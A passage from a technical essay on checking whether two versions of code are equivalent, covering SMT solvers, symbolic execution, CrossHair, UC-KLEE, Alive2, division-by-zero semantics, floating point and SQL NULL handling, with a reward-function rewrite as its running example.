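| "And", "or" and "not" | Usually easy | The combinations are finite, and solvers can rule out many at once |
| Linear arithmetic, such as 2s + n ≤ 10 | Usually easy | Known algorithms settle every case |
| Fixed-width integers | Easy for comparison and addition | The solver can turn each operation into a circuit of bits, but multiplication makes the circuit large |
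| Products of unknowns, such as t·n | Varies | An algorithm exists for real numbers but can be slow, and none settles every case for integers |
| Floating point | Often hard | Rounding adds a large circuit to each operation |
| Strings | Often hard | Lengths have no limit, and some combinations of operations have no known algorithm |
| Loops over collections | Often hard | The number of steps depends on the input |

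The running example contains both a product and a quotient of unknowns, but it is small enough that this doesn't matter. In a larger condition, the programmer could fix t at 0.55 and n at 100, which leaves only linear arithmetic but proves agreement only for those values. Simplifying the formula by writing the old condition as s ≥ t·n too would assume what the solver is supposed to prove.

In an example from University of Washington notes, Z3 took about 0.6 seconds to complete the proof with 64-bit numbers and 20 seconds with 128-bit numbers, but reached no answer with 256-bit numbers. The notes then replace multiplication with an arbitrary function and assume only that squaring y and squaring −y give the same result. The 256-bit proof then took about 0.2 seconds. Without that assumption, Z3 returned a false counterexample in which the function didn't behave like multiplication. A programmer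 who simplifies a formula this way should therefore check any counterexample by running the real code on it.

Solvers can also return "unknown" or run out of time. Neither outcome is evidence that the versions agree or differ. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Alive2, a solver-based tool that checks the rewrites a compiler makes. On 30 correct rewrites with fixed-width numbers and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and timed out on the other 10. It handles loops by checking a fixed number of repetitions, so it misses differences that first appear in later repetitions.

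Liao and colleagues instead had a language model write proofs or suggest counterexamples, and verified each result with the proof checker Lean. This settled 147 of 148 rewrites, including all 10 on which Alive2 had timed out. A wrong proof from the language model does no harm, because Lean rejects it.

Alive2 also uses a looser standard than equivalence. If the old code's behaviour is undefined, as when it divides an integer by zero, the new code may do anything. That suits compilers, but for a rewritten condition it can exempt the zero inputs that most need checking.

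Studies differ in how they count cases the solver can't settle. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) counts a model-written check on strings as formally correct only if a solver proved it equivalent to a reference. *ORSMT* (2026) reports unsettled cases separately. It tested edits to optimisation models, which state a planning problem as a goal and a set of limits. Of 640 edits, the solver proved that 562 changed the meaning and 67 didn't, and it left 11 unresolved. The edits came from operators meant to change the meaning, so even a deliberate change can have no effect.

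### Building the formulas from code

*Symbolic execution* builds the formulas from the code itself, so nobody has to translate the condition by hand, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. It runs a function on symbols that stand for unknown inputs, and at each `if` it follows both branches. For each path, it records the conditions for taking it and the result.

In terms of s and n, the old reward function has three paths and the new one has two, which gives six pairs to compare:

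| Path in the old version | Path in the new version | Can one input follow both? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | s ≥ t·n | Yes, the empty list | 0 and 1 |
| n = 0 | s < t·n | No | – |
| n > 0, s/n ≥ t | s ≥ t·n | Yes | 1 and 1 |
| n > 0, s/n ≥ t | s < t·n | No | – |
| n > 0, s/n < t | s ≥ t·n | No | – |
| n > 0, s/n < t | s < t·n | Yes | 0 and 0 |

*cozy*, by Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, uses this method to compare a compiled program before and after a patch. Two paths are *compatible* if at least one input leads to both. The solver then checks whether a compatible pair can end with different results. In the paper's example, the patch blocks an attack on a database by rejecting any request with more than two semicolons. The tool produced a valid request to store the text ";" that the original program accepted and the patched one rejected.

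*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) classifies pairs of programs as equivalent, partially equivalent or totally different. The two reward functions would be partially equivalent, since they agree on some inputs and differ on others.

Loops make this harder because they multiply the paths. If a function loops over a list of results and uses an `if` to count the ones that passed, each result doubles the number of paths, so a list of 20 results produces more than a million. Checkers therefore usually limit the size of the input or the time they spend.

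### CrossHair on Python functions

CrossHair's `diffbehavior` command compares two Python functions by calling them with symbolic arguments, exploring their paths with an SMT solver, and looking for arguments that lead to different outcomes. It reports these arguments as ordinary Python values, so a programmer can run both functions on them and confirm the difference.

CrossHair's *The Details* gives an example in which a loop that finds the longest string in a list becomes a single call to Python's `max`. The rewrite includes `default=''`, which makes `max` return an empty string for an empty list, as the loop does, instead of raising a `ValueError`. CrossHair prints "No differences found" after 15 attempts and suggests a longer search.

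In another example, a function returns True for "y" and "yes" and False for everything else. The new version also accepts capitals, recognises "n" and "no", and raises a ValueError for any other answer. CrossHair reports two inputs for which the old version returned False. "YES" now returns True, and a string containing only the null character now raises the ValueError. The manual recommends turning such inputs into unit tests, but replacing the null character with something readable, such as "a".

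The option `--exception_equivalence` controls how strictly CrossHair compares exceptions. CrossHair treats two NaN results as equal, even inside lists. The functions' arguments need type annotations, which help determine the inputs CrossHair tries. The annotation `results: list[bool]` excludes None, so a programmer who wants to include it should write `results: list[bool] | None`.

CrossHair's message "No differences found" means only that its search ended without a counterexample. By default, the search stops after five attempts in a row without significant progress, though users can set a time limit instead. If CrossHair has tried every path, it also prints "All paths exhausted, functions are likely the same!", which is stronger evidence but still not a proof.

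A discussion on CrossHair's GitHub page shows this message for two functions that do differ. Each function calls a method on the object it receives. The method adds 2 to a number in one version of the file and 4 in the other. CrossHair gave both functions the same object, so both calls ran the same method. When the programmer compared the two methods directly, CrossHair found the difference immediately.

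CrossHair works best on small pieces of deterministic code. It actually runs the code with whatever arguments it chooses, so the manual advises care with functions that affect anything outside the program. According to CrossHair's project page, Hypothesis can now use it as an optional backend, so a tester can keep an existing property-based test and have a solver help choose the inputs.

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, used CrossHair to compare Python programs written by language models. They sampled several programs for each problem, grouped those that seemed equivalent, and chose one from the largest group. They counted two programs as equivalent if CrossHair found no difference between them within its 15-second limit.

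CrossHair's verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' own tests 88% of the time on average, for pairs in which at least one program was correct. That is good enough for choosing a program from a group, where an occasional mistake does little harm, but it is weak evidence that one particular rewrite is safe.

Many errors came from the solver searching inputs outside the problem's domain. On contest-style problems, agreement rose from 72% to 87% when the researchers gave the solver the limits stated in each problem, such as a list length between 1 and 13. They passed these limits directly instead of adding `assert` statements to the programs, because each assertion creates an extra path that ends in an exception and uses up search time.

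### UC-KLEE and real C code

In *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, Ramos and Engler describe UC-KLEE, an earlier tool that compares C functions. It starts with symbolic arguments and creates data only when a function needs it. When a function first follows a pointer, it explores one path where the pointer is null and another where it leads to newly created memory, so nobody has to add null to a list of tests. If both functions crash with the same type of error, UC-KLEE counts them as agreeing, and if only one crashes, it reports a difference.

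Ramos and Engler tested it on Newlib and uClibc, two versions of the standard C library. They also compared two releases of uClibc from 2010, and compared the functions of one release with themselves. They limited each function to 10 minutes.

| | Newlib and uClibc | Two uClibc releases | Same code twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 143 | 203 | 622 |
| Proved equivalent up to a fixed input size | 66 | 84 | 335 |
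| Difference found | 57 | 20 | 12 |
| Ran out of time with no difference | 15 | 30 | 91 |
| Stopped by a limitation of the tool | 5 | 69 | 184 |

When UC-KLEE compared each of 622 functions with itself, it proved only 335 equivalent, so a failed proof is weak evidence that two versions differ. It also reported 12 differences, all false alarms, and Ramos and Engler used such results to find bugs in UC-KLEE. A programmer can test any equivalence checker the same way before trusting it on a rewrite.

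One of the proofs covers a function that finds the lowest bit set to 1 in an integer. The Newlib version returns 0 if the input is 0, and otherwise checks the bits one at a time in a loop. The uClibc version has no loop and finds the position by testing blocks of bits. UC-KLEE explored all 33 paths in 6.8 seconds and proved that the two versions agree. Without the guard for 0, the Newlib loop would never find a bit in that input, so a rewrite that dropped the guard would probably have failed.

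In the uClibc comparison, UC-KLEE also reported a difference when the list of environment variables was null. The function that removes a variable crashed in the older release but returned normally in the newer one. This difference was a bug fix, as the TypeError on None in the running example might be.

When UC-KLEE reaches a floating-point operation, it replaces the symbol with a single example value, so it can miss a difference that occurs only at other values.

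### Checking code rewritten by AI

Several recent systems use symbolic execution to check code that a language model has translated from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. *Heimdall* (2026) produced formally verified translations for 109 of 115 small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. When a check fails, the counterexample either guides the model's next attempt or exposes a bug in the original C. In the second case, the system requires the translation to agree with the original only on runs that don't trigger the bug.

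Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, had language models translate 176 functions from five C projects. With GPT-4o, 89.8% of the translations compiled, and 72% of those, or about 65% of all the functions, gave equivalent return values under symbolic execution.

RustAssure represents each of the two results as a graph of operations and counts how many changes would turn one graph into the other, instead of using a solver to check whether the results are equal. This is simpler, but equivalent formulas can have different graphs. For non-empty lists, it might report s/n ≥ t and s ≥ t·n as different even though a solver can prove them equivalent.

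Even so, symbolic execution can find mistakes that ordinary tests miss. One translated function decodes a character from text. When the text was invalid, the C version returned the first byte, but the Rust version returned a partly decoded value. The project's tests checked that the function signalled an error, but not what it returned.

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found that another translation from RustAssure lost the distinction between null and empty. A C library for reading comma-separated files has an option to report an unquoted empty field as null, so that a caller can tell `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. The Rust translation couldn't represent null there, so it treated the two the same. RustAssure has no recorded verdict on this function, but its method would have missed the difference because it replaces calls to caller-supplied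 functions with placeholders, and the library reports each field through such a call.

Similar checks exist for *GPU kernels*, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present a checker called Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and use it on kernels optimised by people, language models and compilers. They show that Volta never passes a pair of kernels that aren't equivalent, and that it can prove equivalence for every equivalent pair in a defined class of kernels.

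*LARK* (2026) uses language models to write proofs and Lean to check them. It verified 9 of 10 kernels taken from software for running language models and found a new bug in the tenth. These proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) identifies model-written kernels that pass checks of this kind but fail with floating-point numbers.

A check can also pass without comparing anything. Hassnain examined VERT, a translator whose records listed 90 successful checks with Kani, which checks a program on all inputs up to a limit. None of the 90 runs reached the statement that compares the two results, so the claim that the comparison always held was vacuously true. 21 of the translations that passed were wrong.

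One of these translations computed n² instead of the original's n(2n − 1). For n = 3, it returns 9 instead of 15. The check allowed only 0 and 1 as inputs to the reference copy, and the two formulas agree on both, so even a working comparison on those values would have missed the mistake.

Hassnain surveyed 34 translators, and only Heimdall's check had been tested on translations known to be wrong. For the reward function, such a test takes one extra query. Before relying on an "unsatisfiable" result with n > 0, the programmer can remove that condition and confirm that the solver returns n = 0. If the query is still unsatisfiable, the encoding contains a mistake, such as domain conditions that contradict each other.

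## Why can a proof pass when the running code differs?

A solver proves a statement about formulas, so the proof applies to the running code only where the formulas behave as the code does. They usually match on ordinary inputs. On empty, null, zero or boundary inputs, the code may raise an exception, round a number or overflow, and simple encodings don't model any of these behaviors.

Suppose a programmer writes the condition from the running example on one line, with the guard in front:

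```python
len(r) > 0 and sum(r) / len(r) >= t
```

Someone then swaps the two tests:

```python
sum(r) / len(r) >= t and len(r) > 0
```

In logic, "a and b" means the same as "b and a". If the programmer encodes both lines, using s for the number of passes and n for the number of tests, and asks for an input on which they differ, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists in the encoding. But Python evaluates `and` from left to right and skips the second condition if the first is false. On the empty list, the original line stops at `len(r) > 0` and gives False, while the swapped line first divides 0 by 0 and raises a ZeroDivisionError.

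The solver made no mistake, because the two formulas really are equivalent. Neither formula can express that the evaluation failed.

### Division by zero has a value

SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, makes every function *total*, meaning it has a result for every input. *Reals* (Tinelli, 2010) requires division of real numbers to work as usual when the divisor isn't zero. The term t/0 also stands for some number, but the standard doesn't restrict which one.

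A solver can therefore give division by zero whatever value helps it satisfy the formula. Brown (2024), in *Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers*, gives the example 3/x² + 2 = 0. The left side is greater than 2 for every x except 0, but a solver can satisfy the equation by setting x = 0 and 3/0 = −2. It has to use the same value for 3/0 throughout the formula, but 6/0 doesn't have to be twice that value.

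The value chosen for 0/0 makes no difference to the swapped tests. If n = 0, then n > 0 is false, so both lines are false.

SMT-LIB does define unsigned division by zero for *bit-vectors*, the fixed-width binary integers that processors use. The result is the number whose bits are all 1, which is 255 for 8-bit numbers. The standard originally left this value open too, and solver developers disagreed about what that meant. In *Some further questions on benchmarks status and difficulty*, de Moura (2008) discussed three test formulas for which the solvers Z3 and Yices found solutions. A third solver, Spear, declared two of them unsatisfiable and timed out on the other. A later message by Mate, *benchmarks involving divide by zero*, quotes results for one formula where five solvers were marked wrong and one right. At least four of the five had used all ones as the result of dividing by zero.

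Barrett (2017), in *QF_BV and division by zero*, gave three arguments for making all ones the rule:

- Divider circuits produce this value.
- An open value still hides some bugs, because dividing the same number by zero in two places gives the same result in both.
- Users who want another rule can define their own division.

The main purpose of the change was to make solvers easier to write. Dutertre (2017), in *QF_BV and division by zero*, added that long division by zero produces all ones without any special case. Trevor Hansen would have preferred zero, because all ones has odd consequences for signed numbers, where dividing a positive number by zero gives −1 and dividing a negative one gives 1. Most of the developers favoured all ones, and Barrett, who didn't expect them ever to reach consensus, announced the change in May 2017.

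The main objection came from the users' side. Tjark W. (2014), in *benchmarks involving divide by zero*, argued that a fixed value is an assumption that the real program has to satisfy, and that most users won't know they are making it. Consider a condition on unsigned integers in C that accepts an empty set of tests and otherwise requires an average of at least k points:

> n == 0 || s / n >= k

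If someone deletes the guard, a solver with the all-ones rule proves that nothing has changed, because at n = 0 it sets s/n to the largest number available, which is at least k for every k. The running program would divide by zero and probably crash. If the value of s/0 had been left open, the solver could have chosen one less than k and reported the difference.

Defining division by zero as 0 is no safer than using another fixed value. Brown notes that the proof systems Isabelle and ACL2 define x/0 as 0. Under that rule, removing the guard `n > 0` from `n > 0 and s / n >= t` gives an equivalent condition for every positive t, because 0 ≥ t is false.

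Dutertre had replied in 2014 that users can easily encode a different rule. Tjark W. answered that this is true of any default, but that users must first know about the problem, so the default should assume as little as possible. That argument seems right for someone checking a rewrite. *On SMT Theory Design* (Ait El Hara, Bobot and Bury, 2024) also calls leaving the value open the safe choice for modelling programs, because a proof then holds for every possible value. It describes a third option, in which division takes an extra argument and returns it when the divisor is zero, so the user has to choose the value.

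### Open division makes real arithmetic undecidable

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every formula built from polynomials over the real numbers, even with "for all" and "there exists". Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, shows that no algorithm can do this once the formulas may use SMT-LIB's division, because SMT-LIB leaves the result of dividing by zero open.

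Since x/0 can be a different number for each x, it acts as an unknown function f(x) = x/0. The proof imposes two conditions on it for all real x:

> f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1
>
> if 0 ≤ x < 1, then f(x) = 0

The second condition sets f to 0 between 0 and 1, and the first extends it one unit at a time. For example, f(2.7) = f(1.7) + 1 = f(0.7) + 2 = 2. So f rounds every number down to an integer, and x = f(x) exactly when x is an integer.

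When formulas about real numbers can require their unknowns to be integers, as in Jovanović's example a³ + b³ = c³, no algorithm can decide all of them. Such an algorithm could determine whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

The result doesn't affect the queries for the running example, because its proof needs conditions that apply "for all x" and those queries have none. Jovanović also points out that most test formulas in this category divide only by constants, which causes no problem. Jovanović suggests either fixing a value for x/0 or moving division by variables into a separate theory, and credits Brown with a fuller treatment that includes a similar undecidability example.

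### Adding a "defined" flag

For the swapped tests, the encoding has to record that an error occurred. Assigning x/0 a fixed value wouldn't help, because an error isn't a number.

Adding a guard to every comparison, so that s/n ≥ t becomes "n ≠ 0 and s/n ≥ t", doesn't fix the problem. The guard turns an error into False, so the swapped tests still agree on the empty list. Brown describes the algebra systems Mathematica and Maple as adding such guards.

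Adding guards also makes the answer depend on how the formula is written. Brown compares "some x has 1/x = 0" with "for some x, it is not true that 1/x ≠ 0". These mean the same, but with guards added, the first is false and the second is true. In the second, the guard makes the inner comparison false at x = 0, so the "not" makes the formula true.

Another shortcut is to assume n ≠ 0 for the whole query. This avoids division by zero by excluding the empty list, so the solver can't find the difference.

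A better repair translates each expression into two formulas. One gives its value, and the other is a flag that is true if Python can evaluate the expression without an error. The flag follows from the parts of the expression:

| Expression | Defined when |
|---|---|
| A number or a variable | Always |
| `a + b`, `a * b`, `a >= b` | a and b are both defined |
| `a / b` | a and b are both defined, and b is not zero |
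| `not a` | a is defined |
| `a and b` | a is defined, and b is defined whenever a is true |
| `a or b` | a is defined, and b is defined whenever a is false |
| `x if c else y` | c is defined, and so is the branch it selects |

These rules assume that the variables hold numbers or truth values of the right type. Under the rule for `and`, order matters because an error in `b` counts only if Python evaluates `b`.

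Two versions are equivalent if their flags are equal on every input in the domain and their values are equal wherever the flags are true. In Z3, the query for the swapped tests becomes:

```python
s, n, t = Reals('s n t')
enough = s / n >= t

old_value = And(n > 0, enough)
old_defined = Implies(n > 0, n != 0)

new_value = And(enough, n > 0)
new_defined = n != 0

solver = Solver()
solver.add(0 <= s, s <= n)
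solver.add(Or(old_defined != new_defined,
              And(old_defined, old_value != new_value)))
print(solver.check())
```

The old flag is always true because a positive n is never zero, but the new flag is false when n = 0 because the division comes first. The query is now satisfiable, and every solution has n = 0 and s = 0, the values for an empty list.

Tamil Kumaran, Lööw and Gardner (2026), in *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution*, use the same idea for a larger language. Their encoder turns each expression into an SMT-LIB term and a set of side conditions, such as a divisor being non-zero, and they proved it correct in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They then compared it with the encoder in Gillian, a verification tool, and could translate 75% of Gillian's queries. Among the queries answered with both encoders, the results differed in only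 14 cases, where expressions had different meanings in the two languages. Solving times were similar for all but about 1.5% of queries, so keeping track of errors needn't make a solver much slower.

An encoding with a single error flag doesn't distinguish between types of error, so it would not detect that Ruff's rewrite of `list(x)[0]` changes an IndexError to a StopIteration. If callers handle those exceptions differently, the encoding needs an error code with one value for each type.

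### Refinement

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the tool that checks a compiler's rewrites, also tracks undefined results. It encodes each value in the program as a pair of the value itself and a record of whether it is *poison*, the compiler's term for a result with no meaning, such as the result of shifting a number by too many bits. A separate flag records whether the program has done something with undefined behaviour, such as dividing an integer by zero.

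Alive2 doesn't require these flags to be equal. It checks for *refinement*, which for code without random choices amounts to this:

> wherever the old version is defined, the new version is also defined and gives the same result.

The new version is allowed to be defined on more inputs than the old. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give an example where the old function returns x/y, and the new one returns 8888 if y is 0 and x/y otherwise. Alive2 accepts this change. When they run the check in the other direction, it reports "Source is more defined than target" and gives y = 0 as the counterexample. Moving the guard to the front of the reward condition is likewise a refinement, but moving it to the back isn't.

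Many useful compiler optimisations rely on language rules leaving some cases open. Python's rules, however, specify that division by zero raises an exception, which the caller can catch.

For a reward function, refinement can allow the most harmful change. Suppose the old version, `sum(r) / len(r) >= t`, raises a ZeroDivisionError on an empty list, and the training code records every exception as 0.0. If someone rewrites the condition as `sum(r) >= t * len(r)`, an empty list earns 1.0. This counts as a refinement if the encoding treats the exception as undefined, because the old version then had no result to preserve for that input. A check for equal flags would report the change.

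Refinement is still useful when a rewrite is meant to stop a crash. The programmer can run the check in both directions. If it passes only from old to new, the two versions agree wherever the old one worked, and the new one also handles some inputs on which the old one failed.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on the test suite of LLVM, the compiler it was built for, and reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed when they wrote. The suite's tests often miss such mistakes because they check too little. Lopes and Regehr explain that a test for replacing division with a bit shift might check only that the output contains a shift.

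Some of the bugs came from disagreement about what the code should mean. LLVM has an instruction that selects one of two values, and its documentation was vague about how it handles poison. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules and found several of them in use in different parts of the compiler. An encoder must use one rule, so a proof can be correct under that rule but wrong for the compiler someone runs.

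### Rounding and overflow

Flags don't help with the rounding difference at 55 passes in 100, because both versions of the reward function return a value there.

The programmer has to replace the real numbers with SMT-LIB's theory of floating-point numbers, which includes rounding, to find it. If t is the number Python stores for 0.55 and n is 100, the query has exactly one solution between 0 and 100, s = 55. The encoding must keep the operations in the same order as the code because rearranging them changes the rounding.

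Real arithmetic has no NaN, so a solver using it would prove that `share >= t` and `not share < t` are the same condition. With floating-point arithmetic, the solver can return NaN as a counterexample.

Queries that use SMT-LIB's floating-point theory are often slow, and the theory doesn't match every machine. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's remainder operation rounds differently from SMT-LIB's, and the theory has no equivalent of the 80-bit numbers on some processors.

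Integers can cause a similar problem when code moves between languages. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes asking Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`, and none mentioned that the meaning had changed. Python integers can grow without limit, but a C `int` usually has 32 bits, so n + 1 doesn't fit when n = 2,147,483,647, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then.

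A proof can miss integer overflow when a C function and its Python rewrite both compute n + 1 for a signed 32-bit n. If a programmer encodes both functions with SMT-LIB's unbounded integers, the solver proves them equivalent. If each encoding also includes a flag for whether the result is defined, the flags differ when n is the largest 32-bit value, because the C addition overflows there. The Python function is a refinement of the C function because it returns the same result wherever the C function is defined. A translation from Python to C would fail the refinement check, because the C result is undefined at an input where the Python result is defined.

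Whether the difference matters depends on facts about the program that the function doesn't show. As Trail of Bits notes, the C programmer may have known that n would never get that large, or may have relied on what a particular compiler does on overflow.

Unbounded integers can also produce false counterexamples. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues give the example of 256-bit unsigned numbers, for which a solver might return −1 or 2²⁵⁶ unless the encoding limits the range. Running the counterexample on the real code exposes this mistake, but a false proof is harder to catch because it gives the programmer no input to try.

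### Inputs the encoding can't represent

The queries for the running example contain only numbers, so they don't cover None. To include it, the encoding must allow a value to have one of several types. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues attach a tag to each value of unknown type, such as null, Boolean, number, string or list, and use a function to extract the number from a value tagged as a number. SMT-LIB makes this function total too, so it could return any number when applied to a Boolean. The encoder therefore adds a side condition that the tag is correct.

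For the original reward function and its rewrite, the input r would have the tag "null" or "list". For null, the original's flag is true and the rewrite's is false, so the solver would report None as a counterexample.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

A solver also returns "unsatisfiable" if the assumptions in the query contradict each other, so the proof passes vacuously. This can happen when a programmer adds the assumption n = 0 to study the empty list, forgets to remove it, and later adds n > 0.

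Contradictions can be harder to see when the encoding includes recursive functions. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues give the definition f(x) = f(x) + 1, which would run forever as a program. No number equals itself plus one, so when the definition is treated as a formula, every query that includes it is unsatisfiable. The definition f(x) = f(x) would also run forever, but it places no restriction on f, so the solver can choose any values for it.

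A missing case for the empty list can cause exactly this. Suppose someone defines the length of a list by recursion:

> length(r) = 1 + length(r without its first element)

In Python, `r[1:]` removes the first element, and `[][1:]` is `[]`. SMT-LIB has no official theory of lists yet, but Ait El Hara and colleagues report that the solvers Z3 and cvc5 also return an empty sequence when a program extracts elements past the end. Without a separate case for the empty list, the definition therefore gives length([]) = 1 + length([]). Python would stop with a RecursionError. In the solver, this contradiction makes every proof pass, including proofs about lists that aren't empty.

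Limits on loops can also let a proof pass when the running code differs. Alive2 covers only runs that stay within a set number of loop repetitions. If a loop always needs more, this excludes every input, and the proof passes without checking any of them. Alive2's first query therefore checks whether any precondition is always false.

A programmer can do the same by running the solver on the assumptions alone, without the requirement that the results differ, and it should return "satisfiable". This doesn't detect assumptions that exclude only the empty list, so it's worth repeating the check with n = 0 added, and separately for each other degenerate input in the domain. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for any of these, the proof doesn't cover that input.

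## When is checking every small input enough?

Two versions of a condition have *bounded equivalence* if they agree on every input up to a stated size, such as every list of at most five results. A bounded check tests every input within that limit, so it always includes the empty list. Unlike a full proof, it does not cover larger inputs.

Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling tool Alloy, argued that checking every small input finds most mistakes, because a faulty program or design usually fails on at least one small input. He called this the *small-scope hypothesis*. It generalises about the mistakes people make, and it has exceptions.

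The input size needed to expose a mistake depends on which parts of the input the check holds fixed. In the running example, a bounded check finds the empty-list difference at length 0. If someone then puts the guard back into the new function and the check fixes t at 0.55, the two versions agree on every list of up to 99 results and first differ at length 100. If the check also tries every threshold that Python can store, it finds a difference at length 3, with t just above a third.

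If the inputs already have a size limit, a bounded check can cover all of them. Suppose no task in a training run has more than 100 tests. Both reward functions take a list of True and False values, and their results at a given threshold depend only on the list's length and how many values are True. So 5,151 comparisons cover every such list at one threshold, and about 520,000 cover all 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. This check runs the real code, so it accounts for rounding.

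Database tables usually have no such limit. Researchers have studied bounded checks of database queries closely, and missing values are routine there.

### Null values and empty tables

SQL, the standard language for database queries, uses NULL for a missing value. A comparison with NULL, even `NULL = NULL`, gives unknown rather than true or false. SQL therefore has a *three-valued logic*, in which unknown is also written NULL. The negation of unknown is unknown. A `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if its condition is true, so it drops rows where the condition is false or unknown.

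Suppose the test harness stores its results in a table with one row per test. The column `passed` contains 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, and NULL if the test never finished. A programmer could write "all tests passed" in two ways:

```sql
-- Version A
SELECT COUNT(*) = SUM(passed) FROM results;

-- Version B
SELECT NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM results WHERE passed = 0);
```

Version A compares the number of rows with the total of the `passed` column. Version B checks that no row has `passed = 0`. They give the same result on every non-empty table of ones and zeros.

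On the empty table, `COUNT(*)` is 0 but `SUM(passed)` is NULL, so version A gives NULL. Version B gives true, because an empty table has no failing row. The versions also differ on a table whose only row has NULL in `passed`. `SUM` skips NULL values and returns NULL when no others remain, so version A gives NULL again. In version B, the comparison `passed = 0` is unknown for that row, so `WHERE` drops it and the result is true.

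The surrounding query determines how the NULL affects the reward. With `CASE WHEN ... THEN 1.0 ELSE 0.0 END`, an unknown condition leads to the `ELSE` branch, so version A gives 0.0 on both tables and version B gives 1.0. If the programmer inverts the rule to `CASE WHEN NOT (...) THEN 0.0 ELSE 1.0 END`, version A also gives 1.0, because `NOT` leaves an unknown condition unknown, which still leads to `ELSE`. Swapping the branches of the Python function caused the same problem with NaN.

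### Eight tables that cover every size

For these two queries, tables of up to three rows are enough to prove or disprove equivalence. Version A is true if the table contains at least one 1 and nothing else. It is NULL if the table contains neither a 1 nor a 0, and false in all other cases. Version B is true if the table contains no 0. Both results depend only on which values occur, and not on how often. If the versions differ on any table, they also differ on one that contains each of its values once. There are eight such tables:

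| Values in the table | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| None (empty table) | NULL | true |
| 1 | true | true |
| 0 | false | false |
| NULL | NULL | true |
| 1, 0 | false | false |
| 1, NULL | false | true |
| 0, NULL | false | false |
| 1, 0, NULL | false | false |

The versions differ on three of the eight. The third is a table with one pass and one unfinished test, where the count is 2 and the sum is 1.

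A *completeness bound* is a limit on input size within which two versions must differ if they differ at all. If the two versions agree on every input up to that limit, they are equivalent on inputs of every size.

Suppose the programmer repairs both versions. Version A becomes `COUNT(*) = COALESCE(SUM(passed), 0)`, where `COALESCE` replaces a NULL sum with 0. Version B now checks for rows with `passed <> 1 OR passed IS NULL`. The repaired versions agree on all eight tables and, by the same argument, on every table. Both now give true on the empty table, so an equivalence check won't reveal that a program with no test results gets the full reward.

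The argument also assumes that the column contains only 1, 0 and NULL. If the harness could record a 2, say for a test that passed on a second attempt, the repaired versions would still agree on every table with at most one row. But on a table with the values 2 and 0, the sum and the count are both 2, so version A gives true and version B gives false. A database constraint that allows only 1, 0 and NULL would make the proof valid again.

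### A bound for a class of queries

Finding a completeness bound by hand takes some thought for each pair. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) derives one for a whole class of queries. Its first example is a pair that lists the names of VIP customers, where `cid` is the customer's number:

```sql
-- Query A
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip';

-- Query B
SELECT name FROM
  (SELECT DISTINCT cid, name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip') D;
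```

Query A returns each name once, while query B returns a name once for each customer who has it. The two agree on every table with one row, but if the table contains two VIP customers called Ana, query A returns "Ana" once and query B returns it twice.

According to older results, one row in a table is enough to expose any difference between two queries if each query mentions that table only once and the queries either both remove all duplicates or both keep all of them. Query B removes some duplicates and keeps others, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

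The new bound on the number of rows is

> 2ʷ × a

Here a is the number of *atoms* in the larger query, where an atom is one mention of a table. The value of w depends on which columns can make a query return the same row several times. In query B, "Ana" appears twice because `cid`, which the query doesn't return, has two values. A column like this, whose different values add copies to the answer, is a *multiset variable*. The *multiset width* w is the largest number of distinct multiset variables in any single atom of the two queries. Query B has one, `cid`, and query A has none, so w = 1. Each query mentions one table, so a = 1 and the bound is 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows.

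The 2 comes from counting how many copies of a row each query returns. If the table holds N VIP customers who share a name, query A returns the name once and query B returns it N times, so the counts are equal at N = 1 and differ at N = 2. With several multiset variables, the paper gives each its own number of values, N₁, N₂ and so on, and shows that the number of copies is a polynomial in those numbers. If two queries return the same rows but different numbers of copies, their polynomials must differ for at least one choice in which every Nᵢ is 1 or 2. An atom with w multiset variables therefore needs at most 2ʷ rows.

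The bound grows quickly with w. In another of the paper's examples, two queries join three tables to find customers who ordered an electronics product. One returns a customer once per product and the other once per item ordered. The second query has six multiset columns in the table of orders, so the bound is 2⁶ × 3 = 192 rows. Most of those columns contain details, such as the date, that neither query compares or returns. Merging these unused columns into one reduces w to 3 and the bound to 24 rows. The bound can also be higher than necessary. For one pair of queries with four atoms each, it is 16 rows, but three are enough.

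A search up to this bound is a proof for *conjunctive queries*, which join tables and keep the rows that meet several conditions. The paper extends the result to some queries that compare a column with a constant, and to many databases with declared *keys*, columns that identify each row uniquely. It leaves sums, averages and tables with duplicate rows to later work, and its definitions don't include NULL. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the two ways of writing "all tests passed", which use `SUM` and `NOT EXISTS`.

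### What a search of small databases finds

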